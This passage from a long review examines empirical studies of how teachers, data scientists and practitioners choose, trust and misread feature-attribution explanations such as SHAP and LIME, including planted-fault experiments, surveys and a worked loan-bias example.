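The teachers imagined a role when they chose an explanation, but the interviewer did not ask them to make a specific decision, such as which students should get extra help or whether to add quizzes. The explanations were also anonymous, which makes familiarity an unlikely cause of the teachers' choices but also kept them from choosing an explanation by the question it answered. A teacher who wanted to compare failing students with passing ones could not tell which chart, if any, made that comparison.

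After the teachers had chosen an explanation, the interviewer showed them the features whose importance had changed most between the two courses and asked how they could use this in course design. Eighteen of the 21 (86%) had at least one idea, such as reordering the material, shortening videos or starting with easier quiz questions. This step didn't use the explanation each teacher had chosen, so it can't show whether a better choice would have led to better ideas.

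The teachers rated their agreement with these comparisons between courses at 4 out of 5 for the programming pair and 3.81 for the quiz pair. Swamy and colleagues conclude that the combined results are more trustworthy than any single method, but the teachers never rated the single methods on that scale. Their other ratings, which averaged between 2.09 and 2.8, were of how closely the three charts agreed with one another.

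Even a perfectly accurate attribution only describes how the network uses clicks to predict who will pass, but a teacher redesigning a course needs to know what would happen if the course changed. For example, students who attempt many problems may pass because they are motivated. The number of problems attempted would then be a useful predictor, but setting more problems might not help students pass.

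## How data scientists weigh SHAP against their own expectations

Some survey participants said they relied on intuition, and the teachers may have too, but neither study observed anyone using an attribution to investigate a model. Observation studies give data scientists a dataset, a trained model and a set of charts, and record how they respond when something looks odd.

### Faults planted in the data

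In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues hid faults in a dataset from the 1994 US census and watched 11 people at a large technology company work with it. The participants included applied data scientists, machine-learning researchers and interns. Each worked with a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP on a model built from decision trees. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can see how it works directly from a plot.

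One fault imitated a common way of filling gaps in data. The researchers replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average, 38. The models learned that 38-year-olds are unusually likely to earn a lot, and the charts correctly showed a spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed a problem, even though the researchers counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing as noticing.

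Others saw the spike and found reasons to accept it. One GAM user wasn't sure why age 38 had such a strong influence, but decided that it "makes sense" because the explanation clearly showed it. A SHAP user compared averages in the data, found the same pattern and concluded "All's good!" That check could not have exposed the fault, which was in the data itself. When SHAP matches the data, it suggests only that the model has learned the data well.

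Some participants trusted the tool because of its reputation. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another admitted not fully understanding SHAP values, but knew that SHAP was popular and assumed there was a reason for showing them. This is a weak kind of familiarity because it rests on other people's use of the tool. Only two participants made little use of the charts, and one of them became sceptical of SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its values.

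Baghele (2021) repeated the exercise with ten data scientists and a home-equity credit dataset in *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, a master's thesis written with the Dutch bank ING. Five of the data scientists used SHAP and five used a GAM. The table compares the faults that were planted in the data in both studies.

| Planted fault | Noticed, Kaur and colleagues (of 11) | Noticed, Baghele (of 10) |
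|---|---|---|
| Missing values replaced by the average, causing a spike | 4 | 9 |
| One category listed under several names | 1 | 1 |
| The same information in two columns | 3 | 2 |
| Arbitrary categories made from a number | 3 | 1 |

The difference in the first row is larger than chance would usually produce, but nobody knows what caused it. Baghele's participants may have found a spike in credit data more suspicious, or the spike may have stood out more on their charts. They did no better on the other three faults.

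Not every participant who noticed the spike acted on it. One called it interesting, wondered why it happened, and still gave the explanation the top rating of 7 for reasonableness. Another proposed removing the suspicious rows and refitting the model, which would have been a good test. Baghele found under-use of the tools in five participants and over-trust in three, and nobody cited a tool's popularity. So over-trust is not universal, even among people doing nearly the same task.

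### Blaming the model for a false chart

Kaur and colleagues followed their observations with a survey of 197 data scientists, using the same data and models. They showed 97 of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These explanations were false, unlike the spike at 38, which was a correct explanation of a faulty model.

The false charts did not significantly change how reasonable the explanations seemed to participants, but they did lower participants' confidence in the model. Kaur and colleagues find this reassuring because it shows that people responded to the charts' content, not just their presence. But the models were the same in both groups, and only the labels had changed, so participants who trusted the charts blamed the model for an error in the explanation. They had little chance of discovering this because the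 survey didn't let them run the model.

Participants also invented reasons for what they saw. One person shown a false chart thought it made sense that being white, married and college-educated would indicate a high income. Another, shown a correct chart, thought widowed people would earn more because they inherit assets, although an inheritance isn't earnings. About two thirds of participants rated the model closer to ready for deployment than not. Yet only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant on a chart explaining one prediction, and another 16.4% could partly describe it.

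Data scientists with more machine learning experience tended to be slightly less confident in the explanations, with a correlation of −0.17. Kaur and colleagues call this correlation strong, but it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in confidence.

### Working with and without SHAP

Neither study shows how well the participants would have done without the tools. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested this with 119 practitioners. One group of 25 received SHAP charts for a model of the census data, again with the spike at 38. A control group of 25 received a model without ready-made explanations and had to find or write code for any they wanted. Three more groups used other tools.

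Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and model. The SHAP group got 42.4% right and took 4.6 minutes on average, while the control group got 59.2% right and took 19.7 minutes. The accuracy gap is a little less than one question out of five.

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues propose that participants were satisficing, or settling for an answer that seemed good enough. Some participants with simple charts wrote that the charts matched what "common sense would suggest". To test for satisficing, the researchers had included wrong answers that were tempting because of how the charts looked or because of common beliefs about income.

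The published totals support only part of this account. Each group gave 125 answers. The accuracy figures and the counts of each type of answer imply that the control group chose 44 tempting wrong answers and the SHAP group 48. The larger difference was in wrong answers that were not designed to be tempting, which the control group chose 7 times and the SHAP group 24 times. The experiment is good evidence that people with ready-made charts answer faster and less accurately, but weaker evidence that they go wrong by choosing what they expected.

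### Novices and experts on the Titanic data

If beginners trust SHAP too much, experience might correct that. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 experts with 11 novices. Each participant received a notebook containing Titanic passenger data, a tree-based model that predicted who survived, and several kinds of SHAP chart. Participants explored the notebook while thinking aloud and could write their own code. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions, using SHAP or any other method.

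The labels "expert" and "novice" are fairly loose here. All 23 participants were between 21 and 30, and at least five were students. Half of the experts had 15 months of job experience or less, while three novices had more than two years. Experts were supposed to score at least 67% on a test of AI literacy, but seven of the 11 novices scored higher than that and one expert scored lower. Naqvi and colleagues say they reassigned people in "rare cases", when an interview contradicted the test score, but eight mismatches among 23 people is not rare. They had some reason to distrust the test, because many high scorers in an earlier round of recruitment turned out to know little and to be using generative AI during the session.

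The novices moved quickly from the data to the charts and treated SHAP as the ground truth. They examined the plots closely, went back to them often and cited them as the only reason for their answers. This openness had benefits, as when one novice kept returning to the plots because some results contradicted their expectations.

It also left errors uncorrected. Another novice remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely than women to survive the Titanic, and was satisfied when the explanation of one passenger's prediction agreed. In fact, women survived far more often than men, as a different novice correctly read from a plot. The first novice had probably misread the chart and then used the misreading to confirm a prediction, when one line of code counting survivors by sex would have shown the mistake.

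Experts first considered what the data was for, then formed hypotheses and used SHAP to check them. They often dismissed its output. Some preferred simpler tools, and one would "just plot the age distribution" instead. That plot describes the passengers but cannot show how the model uses age.

Other experts distrusted SHAP because they couldn't see how it calculated its values. One rightly asked whether a value of −0.86 was a slope. It is not, because SHAP values are amounts, not rates.

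Several experts also blamed SHAP for problems in the data and model. Some charts suggested that the model had overfitted, meaning that it had learned the peculiarities of a few unusual passengers, and these experts took the odd patterns as further evidence against SHAP. Naqvi and colleagues don't report how many made this mistake. Only two experts correctly distinguished SHAP from these problems and saw that the charts could help to find them.

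### Higher scores for the novices

Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%. Their confidence was almost the same, at 5.95 and 6.1 out of 7. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the difference in scores more to working style than to ability. They say the novices inspected every plot and remembered the details, while the experts skimmed.

This is plausible, because several of the questions tested whether people could read SHAP charts. The novices also spent more of their session on the SHAP tutorial than the experts did (12.1% against 8.7%). But both groups spent about 32% of their time on the SHAP charts themselves, so the experts did not dismiss SHAP without looking at it.

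The difference may also be due to chance. It is two thirds of one question, and with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 points in the novices'. The scores suggest that the experts' scepticism gave them no large advantage on these questions, and that the experts didn't realise this. They don't show that novices understand models better or that trusting SHAP is the better policy.

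The evidence for the contrast in behaviour comes from quotations and the researchers' coding of transcripts, and here too the groups are not perfectly separate. The paper quotes P12 as an expert and P23 as a novice, but its list of participants labels P12 a novice and P23 an expert.

### How a correct explanation can look wrong

The novice who misread the plot accepted SHAP's output because they trusted the tool, while the experts who blamed SHAP rejected its output because it surprised them. The second mistake is less familiar but can be just as harmful, because a correct explanation of a biased model will surprise anyone who believes the model is sound.

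Suppose the lender from the earlier examples trains a new model on past decisions by its loan officers, who treated people from one neighbourhood harshly. The model learns to do the same:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2 - 0.8\,x_3$$

As before, $x_1$ is years in the job and $x_2$ is savings in units of $10,000. The new feature $x_3$ is 1 for people from that neighbourhood and 0 for everyone else. An applicant with three years in the job and $20,000 saved gets 1.2 points and is refused if they are from that neighbourhood, but gets 2 points and the loan if they are not.

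The developer computes Shapley values with the baseline (0, 0, 0) and gets 1 for the job, 1 for savings and −0.8 for the neighbourhood. These values are correct, but the developer believes the model bases its decisions on people's finances, so the −0.8 looks like a flaw in the method. They try again with a baseline from the applicant's neighbourhood, (0, 0, 1), and get 1, 1 and 0. These values are also correct, but they can't show any effect of the neighbourhood, because it is the same for the applicant and the baseline.

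A developer who chooses by expectation keeps the second list, and the model continues to refuse people loans because of where they live. Developers who trust the model more are more likely to do this. They could find the fault by changing $x_3$ from 1 to 0 and running the model again. The score would rise from 1.2 to 2, which is high enough to get the loan.

This doesn't mean that expectations should count for nothing. Suppose the developer thinks beforehand that there is a 10% chance that the model uses the neighbourhood. Suppose also that SHAP always gives the neighbourhood a large score if the model uses it, and does so by mistake 5% of the time if the model doesn't. When the large score appears, the chance that the model really uses the neighbourhood is

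$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.69$$

So even someone who was 90% sure that the model was sound should now think it probably isn't. Rejecting the score would be the better bet only if SHAP made this mistake more than about 11% of the time. Its error rate might be that high if the developer used too few samples, but they can check this by running SHAP again with more.

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that expertise can make people neglect how faithfully an explanation describes a model. The study showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students images with highlighted regions that supposedly explained a classifier's prediction, along with a score for the explanation's faithfulness to the classifier. Participants then said whether they would recommend the classifier. For chest X-rays, the doctors' answers depended on whether the highlighted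 region made medical sense, and hardly at all on the faithfulness score. The students' answers tended to follow the score, though not all of the students' results were statistically significant.

The same students behaved like the doctors after the researchers taught them to tell male from female monarch butterflies, so even a brief lesson may be enough to make people judge an explanation by what they know about the subject. The researchers invented the classifiers and explanations and made the faithfulness scores extreme, typically around 0.05 or 0.95. This makes the doctors' answers more striking, because an explanation that scores 0.05 reveals almost nothing about the classifier, no matter what it highlights.

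*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes a judge reading an explanation of a prediction about reoffending, and suggests that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The developer in the loan example has a faithful explanation that isn't convincing, but discarding it harms the applicant just as much.

### In defence of prior knowledge

One expert wanted to "first understand the objective" of any new dataset, and another formed a hypothesis about whether a passenger's cabin was related to their class before preparing the data. Starting this way is useful because, as a participant in the study by Kaur and colleagues pointed out, it is hard to evaluate the tool's output without a hypothesis. For example, someone with no expectations about age has no reason to question a spike at 38.

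Starting from the purpose of the data is similar to starting from a question, which is the common advice. The experts thought about what they wanted to learn before they looked at the charts, while the novices used the charts to decide what to explore. Some experts also asked about the settings used to compute the SHAP values.

People use the Titanic dataset to ask who survived and why, which is a different question from whether a model trained on it relies on age. The experts' knowledge became a problem when they used what they believed about the world to judge an explanation of the model. One expert described looking at explanations and then trying to "justify it against my intuition".

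Prior knowledge is most useful for deciding what to check. Four of Baghele's ten participants wanted to ask colleagues on the business side whether the model's behaviour made sense.

### One attribution method at a time

None of these data scientists had to choose between two attributions of the same prediction. Naqvi and colleagues gave everyone SHAP, and in the other studies each person used a single tool. Experts who rejected SHAP mostly turned to their own code and plots. The studies show how trust and surprise affect the way people treat one explanation, but not which one they would keep if SHAP and LIME disagreed. A data scientist might stay with SHAP because they know it, or switch to LIME because its list looks more sensible.

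In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without formal training in machine learning. The participants saw three explanations of a credit card limit decision at once: SHAP values, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the prediction changes as one feature varies. They often settled on the explanation they found most intuitive and used it for every question. They treated the other explanations as confirmation if these seemed to agree with it, and ignored any that were hard to reconcile with it.

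One participant judged feature importance from the shape of the curves, which don't show it, and felt vindicated when the SHAP values seemed to match. Another could not make sense of the SHAP values and relied on the curves alone. Data scientists might be more careful, but SHAP and LIME look more alike than these three explanations do, which could make it even harder to notice that two lists measure different things.

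## How practitioners say they select explanation methods

A data scientist who runs only SHAP never finds out whether LIME would have disagreed, so what matters is the initial choice of which method to install and learn. Using only one method may be common, since Zhou and colleagues found that 86% of genomics papers used a single interpretation method. In a survey and several sets of interviews about this initial choice, practitioners mostly mentioned convenience, popularity and the limits of their workplace, but the researchers seldom asked whether the method suited the question it was meant to answer.

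### Four reasons to choose from

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 43 people with direct experience of explaining models. The main results exclude nine who used only models simple enough to read directly, and so never had to choose among explanation methods. Of the remaining 34 respondents, 24 worked in academia and six in industry. The results therefore mostly describe academics, although the paper often calls the respondents practitioners.

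Each respondent described a recent project. Twenty-four (70.6%) had used feature attribution, and their 24 mentions covered 16 different techniques. Since each technique was mentioned at least once, none could have had more than nine mentions. Even if SHAP was the most popular, most mentions were of other techniques.

The respondents then said why they had chosen their method, and could tick more than one reason:

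| Reason | Share | People (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 18 |
| Popular | 47.1% | 16 |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% | 10 |
| User-friendly interface for the end user | 23.5% | 8 |

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that ease of implementation influences the choice more than rigour does. The counts support this only loosely, because all ten people who cited research could also have cited ease.

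A more serious limitation is that the questionnaire, reproduced in the appendix, lists only the four reasons in the table, and "it fits my purpose" is not among them. Someone who picked integrated gradients to compare a refused applicant with an approved one would have had to tick a different reason. The survey therefore can't show that people ignore their purpose when they choose a method.

The question asked only why respondents chose their specific method "within the chosen class", where the classes include feature attribution, counterfactual explanations and explanations written by language models. A person who wanted to tell customers how to get a loan may have chosen counterfactuals for that reason, as nine respondents may have done, and then picked the best-documented package. The results would show only the reason for the second choice. The answers also come from all 34 respondents,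 including the ten who used no feature attribution.

Twenty respondents wanted to understand patterns in their data, 20 wanted to increase trust, 18 wanted to debug or improve a model, and three had to comply with regulations. The published tables don't break the methods down by goal, so they don't show whether respondents who were debugging used different techniques from those who were trying to build trust. Such a difference would be some evidence that respondents chose methods according to the question they wanted to answer. But with 24 mentions spread over 16 techniques, a breakdown would probably show very little.

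### Why asking about purpose might not help

Adding "it fits my purpose" to the list may not improve it much, because a classroom experiment suggests that many people would tick that option whether or not it was true.

In *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (Tjaden, 2025), 124 students explained a model that grades diabetic eye disease from smartphone photographs. Each student received one of six policies on what the explanations should be like. The policies were short or long, and stated one of two purposes (preserving people's dignity or helping humans and AI work together) or no purpose. Each student submitted one explanation of the model as a whole and two of individual predictions, and assessed whether they had followed their policy.

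For the individual predictions, 85% used LIME or Anchor, which highlight the most influential regions of an image. Nineteen percent of submissions used another tool, such as SHAP, which can also score the patient's age and gender. The purpose stated in the policy had no significant effect on what students submitted, and Tjaden generally couldn't tell from an explanation which purpose its author had received. Yet 58% of students given a short policy claimed their explanation was effective for its purpose, as did 28% of those given a long one.

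The experiment is one of the few in which researchers varied the purpose and watched what people did, but it is weak evidence that people disregard purpose, because the purposes were so abstract. Preserving dignity, for example, gives no reason to choose LIME over integrated gradients. A fairer test would ask some students what the doctor should photograph again and others what separates this patient from a healthy one. The participants were students on a course, and Tjaden notes that they may have used LIME and Anchor because they had come across them before.

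### How people check an explanation once they have it

A poor first choice of method would matter less if practitioners could detect it later. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked respondents how they had checked whether their explanations were correct, 15 of the 34 (44.1%) said they had compared them with expert knowledge. Thirteen had run sanity checks suited to the subject, 12 had used a quantitative metric and four had done a user study. Five had not checked but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations. Three had not checked and weren't sure whether the explanations were correct.

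Those last two groups make up the 23.5% who, according to the paper, either assumed faithfulness or did not evaluate it. Only the five relied on expectation in the sense used here, since the three who were unsure didn't claim that anything had reassured them.

The 15 who used expert knowledge may have a similar problem, because an expert can judge whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful to the model. The question used the word "correctness", which respondents could easily have taken to mean whether the explanation was true of the world. Some of the 15 may also have used a metric, because they could tick several answers.

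Fifteen respondents also said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. This makes it harder to blame them for choosing a method by its popularity, since people who can't judge an explanation have little else to base the choice on.

### What language-technology experts use

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) contacted 94 experts for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* and interviewed 15 people who work on explaining models of text. Their participant list has ten people from industry and five from universities, but elsewhere in the paper they count nine and six, perhaps because one of the ten works in a research laboratory.

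All 15 experts used perturbation methods, which alter the input and measure how the output changes. Eight named SHAP and seven named LIME. Dhaini and colleagues report that each expert used one or both, but the counts total 15, so if every expert named at least one, nobody named both. In that case, nobody in this group would have been in a position to see SHAP and LIME disagree.

That is very different from the interviews by Krishna and colleagues, in which 22 of 25 data scientists said they almost always use several methods. The difference may come from the wording of the questions. Krishna and colleagues asked how often people explain a prediction with more than one method, while Dhaini and colleagues asked which methods they use, and respondents may have named only their main tool.

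Some practitioners named methods other than SHAP and LIME. Six used gradient methods such as integrated gradients, and three mentioned attention scores (which come from inside a language model), word representations designed to be explainable, or decision trees. They ran additional methods alongside SHAP or LIME mostly to get a different type of explanation or to compare explanations, but it isn't clear whether these reasons apply to all nine mentions or only to the last three.

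A decision tree produces rules, so an expert who adds one to a SHAP list learns something new, and there is little room for the two to conflict. An expert who adds integrated gradients to check SHAP may find that the two conflict. Dhaini and colleagues don't report what anyone did when the results differed, but some experts complained that explanations from different methods were hard to compare because there are no benchmarks for them.

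Some practitioners wanted datasets in which people have marked the words that justify each answer, so that they could test explanations against those words. Such datasets would make methods easier to compare, but they record the words a person would rely on, so a method could score well by highlighting sensible words that the model ignores.

The experts all used SHAP or LIME, but for different purposes. Some wanted to reassure doctors or clients, some had to comply with regulations, and others were looking for the cause of a model's errors. Their use of the same tools suggests that they didn't match the method to the question, but a user can answer several questions with one tool by changing the baseline, and the experts' settings are unknown. Dhaini and colleagues think the reason may be practical, since most of the projects involved classifying texts, which both tools do well.

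Only four of the 15 (27%) considered their methods sufficient for their goals. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of 34 (76%) said that explanations had helped significantly or moderately. Both figures can be accurate, because a method can help a great deal in one project and still fall short of what its user needs. People who found explanations useful may also have been more willing to answer a survey about them.

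### Colleagues, clients and budgets

People at companies seldom choose an explanation method alone. *From Discovery to Adoption* describes interviews with 18 practitioners who worked with text data at one large technology company.

 

Although the practitioners' tasks varied, they ran into nearly identical difficulties. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) traces these to how people formulate the problem, the social nature of such investigations, and differences in practice between parts of the company that have to work together. A team that has never agreed on what it wants to know can't choose a method to fit its question, however well its members understand the methods.

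*How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) found similar problems among 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Seven complained that there are no standard approaches, so each project needs its own decision. One of the seven said the biggest challenge was "the absence of readily available tools or solutions", which often meant writing custom software. Another found it hard to get clear requirements and to work out who the explanation was for. Three mentioned limited resources, such as computing power for large systems that have to respond in real time.

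The largest group, ten of the 14, struggled to explain models to people without technical training. Practitioners used SHAP and LIME mainly with engineers and other specialists, and had no standard method for anyone else. One data scientist with ten years of experience used Shapley values for technical staff, but gave plots, rules and "what if" explanations to clients making business decisions. The choice depended on who was asking, which is close to one of the signs of choosing by question. But it was between types of explanation, so it gives little evidence of how this data scientist would choose between SHAP and integrated gradients.

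Cost may also discourage practitioners from using the type of explanation that fits the question. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators. One described counterfactual explanations as "a very expensive search if it's a big model". A refused applicant who asks how to get the loan needs a counterfactual, but a lender with a large model and a small budget may send a list of SHAP values instead. Costs depend on scale, however, and a participant whose bank used AI less heavily reported no major expenses from running explanations.

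Another participant showed SHAP plots to a business team, which couldn't understand them because it was "so used to the regression coefficients". The participant then sorted the features by hand into those with a linear, an inverse or a complex relationship to the score. Evite and colleagues call this a translation layer, but the sorting may have given the team different information from what was in the SHAP plots. The team seems to have wanted to know how the score moves as a feature changes, which a regression coefficient shows but a SHAP value doesn't. A plot of the score against each feature might have served the team better from the start.

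### How strong the default to SHAP is

When Krishna and colleagues made people choose between two explanations, KernelSHAP was the clear favourite. Elsewhere SHAP's lead is smaller or absent:

| Study | People | What they were asked to do | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues, survey | 19 with relevant work experience | name the methods they use | SHAP 14, LIME 14, gradient methods 13 |
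| Dhaini and colleagues | 15 language-technology experts | name the methods they use | SHAP 8, LIME 7, gradient methods 6 |
| Habiba and colleagues | 14 practitioners | describe how they explain their systems | SHAP or Shapley values 5, LIME 1 |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 34, mostly academics | describe one recent project | 16 attribution techniques in 24 mentions |
| Tjaden | 124 students | explain an image model | LIME or Anchor 85%, tools such as SHAP 19% |

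The figures aren't directly comparable, because people who list every method they use will name more than people who describe one project, and images and tables need different tools. But the figures suggest that practitioners default to a small set of well-known tools, of which SHAP is the most common for tables. This default has at least three possible explanations: practitioners may not know the alternatives, they may be sensibly saving effort, or their software and employers may offer nothing else.

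### Not knowing the alternatives

Most practitioners seem to know that other methods exist. Respondents to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues named 16 attribution techniques between them, and about two in five of the language-technology experts used gradient methods.

Many more don't know how to decide between the methods they have heard of. Eight of the 34 survey respondents (23.5%) said that they had not known which method to choose, and nine had found it unclear how to set a method's parameters. The second problem is as important as the first, because a different baseline can change the top feature as easily as a different method can. These are also only the people who noticed a difficulty. Someone who has never thought about baselines would not report trouble in choosing one.

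Experience may not solve this problem. In a follow-up with seven practitioners, *From Discovery to Adoption* describes self-reported experts as "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular teaching as they work, whatever their background. This fits Kaur and colleagues' earlier finding that few data scientists could accurately describe what a SHAP chart's axis meant. These findings suggest that teaching practitioners what each method measures would help more than listing the available methods.

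The students' preference for LIME and Anchor also fits this account, if those were the tools they had learned. But the difference in data could explain the preference too, since both tools highlight parts of an image.

### Saving effort

Using a familiar tool can be reasonable even for someone who knows the alternatives well. Learning a new method takes time, and the result may be the same. Suppose that it takes $c$ days to learn a second method, that the familiar one leads to an avoidable mistake in a share $p$ of projects, and that each mistake costs $L$ days. Over $n$ projects, learning the second method pays off if

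$$n\,p\,L > c$$

If learning takes two days and prevents a ten-day mistake in 5% of projects, it saves half a day per project on average. The data scientist recovers the two days after four projects. Sticking with SHAP could therefore be sensible for someone who explains a model once a year, but not for someone who does it every week.

The most common reason in the survey, ease of implementation or good documentation, supports this reading, as does the fact that 15 of the 34 said their explanations had helped significantly. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) describes another way to save effort. SHAP's software can explain single predictions or the whole model and draws several kinds of chart, while LIME explains only single predictions, with one chart each, so a team that learns SHAP can use it for more tasks.

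Popularity can save effort too, because a widely used package has more tutorials and more people to find its bugs. But popularity is a poor sign of quality when everyone uses it to choose. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* compares ten methods by their stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like. SHAP and LIME had the most stars, and both totals were growing. Most developers check a tool's stars before adopting it, so an early lead can keep growing even if a later method is better.

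The calculation also assumes that the data scientist can estimate $p$. The 15 respondents who didn't know how to check an explanation's quality could not have estimated it, and would not have learned from their mistakes. They had no good way to tell whether they were right to save the effort.

Another problem is that a mistake may harm someone other than the data scientist who chose the method. If a lender sends a refused applicant a misleading list, the applicant may spend a year improving the wrong thing. The data scientist loses nothing unless someone complains, so for them $L$ is close to zero and learning another method is never worth the effort. Saving effort is easiest to defend when data scientists are debugging their own models, because they then bear the consequences themselves.

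### Nothing else on offer

Only four of the 34 survey respondents said they had not found an easy off-the-shelf implementation. But thirteen had trouble fitting explanation methods into their existing systems, and ten lacked computing resources or data. Most of the 34 were academics, who usually have more freedom than bank employees to install the software they want.

The language-technology experts had more complaints about software. Some had struggled with unmaintained packages, and they wanted existing tools to cover tasks other than classification, such as generating text. Dhaini and colleagues also report that the usual methods need too much memory and computation to be feasible on large language models. A team that wants to keep using SHAP or LIME may therefore have to use a smaller model.

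The practitioners who complained about missing tools in the interviews by Habiba and colleagues lacked a way to explain models to people other than their technical colleagues, for whom they already had SHAP. Better tools for that purpose might replace SHAP in conversations with customers, but would not affect whether a data scientist debugging a model uses SHAP or integrated gradients.

Data scientists who use SHAP on tree models do so partly because their choice of model rules out gradient methods. This cannot explain why participants in the survey by Krishna and colleagues preferred KernelSHAP, because they could freely pick any of the six methods.

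Employers may have more influence over the type of explanation than over the choice among attribution methods. In the interviews, one finance professional called counterfactuals expensive for large models, and another recalled a business team that couldn't understand SHAP plots. Nobody described a manager or regulator who insisted on SHAP over integrated gradients. There is better evidence that people choose the attribution tool that is easiest to use, and that many of them can't tell what they would gain from another.

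Researchers could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. They could install a second method for one group of data scientists, teach another group what each method measures, and penalize a third for wrong answers. If people switched methods only when a second one was installed, they had lacked tools. If they switched only after the teaching, they had lacked the knowledge to choose. If they switched only when penalized, they had known enough to choose but had been saving effort.
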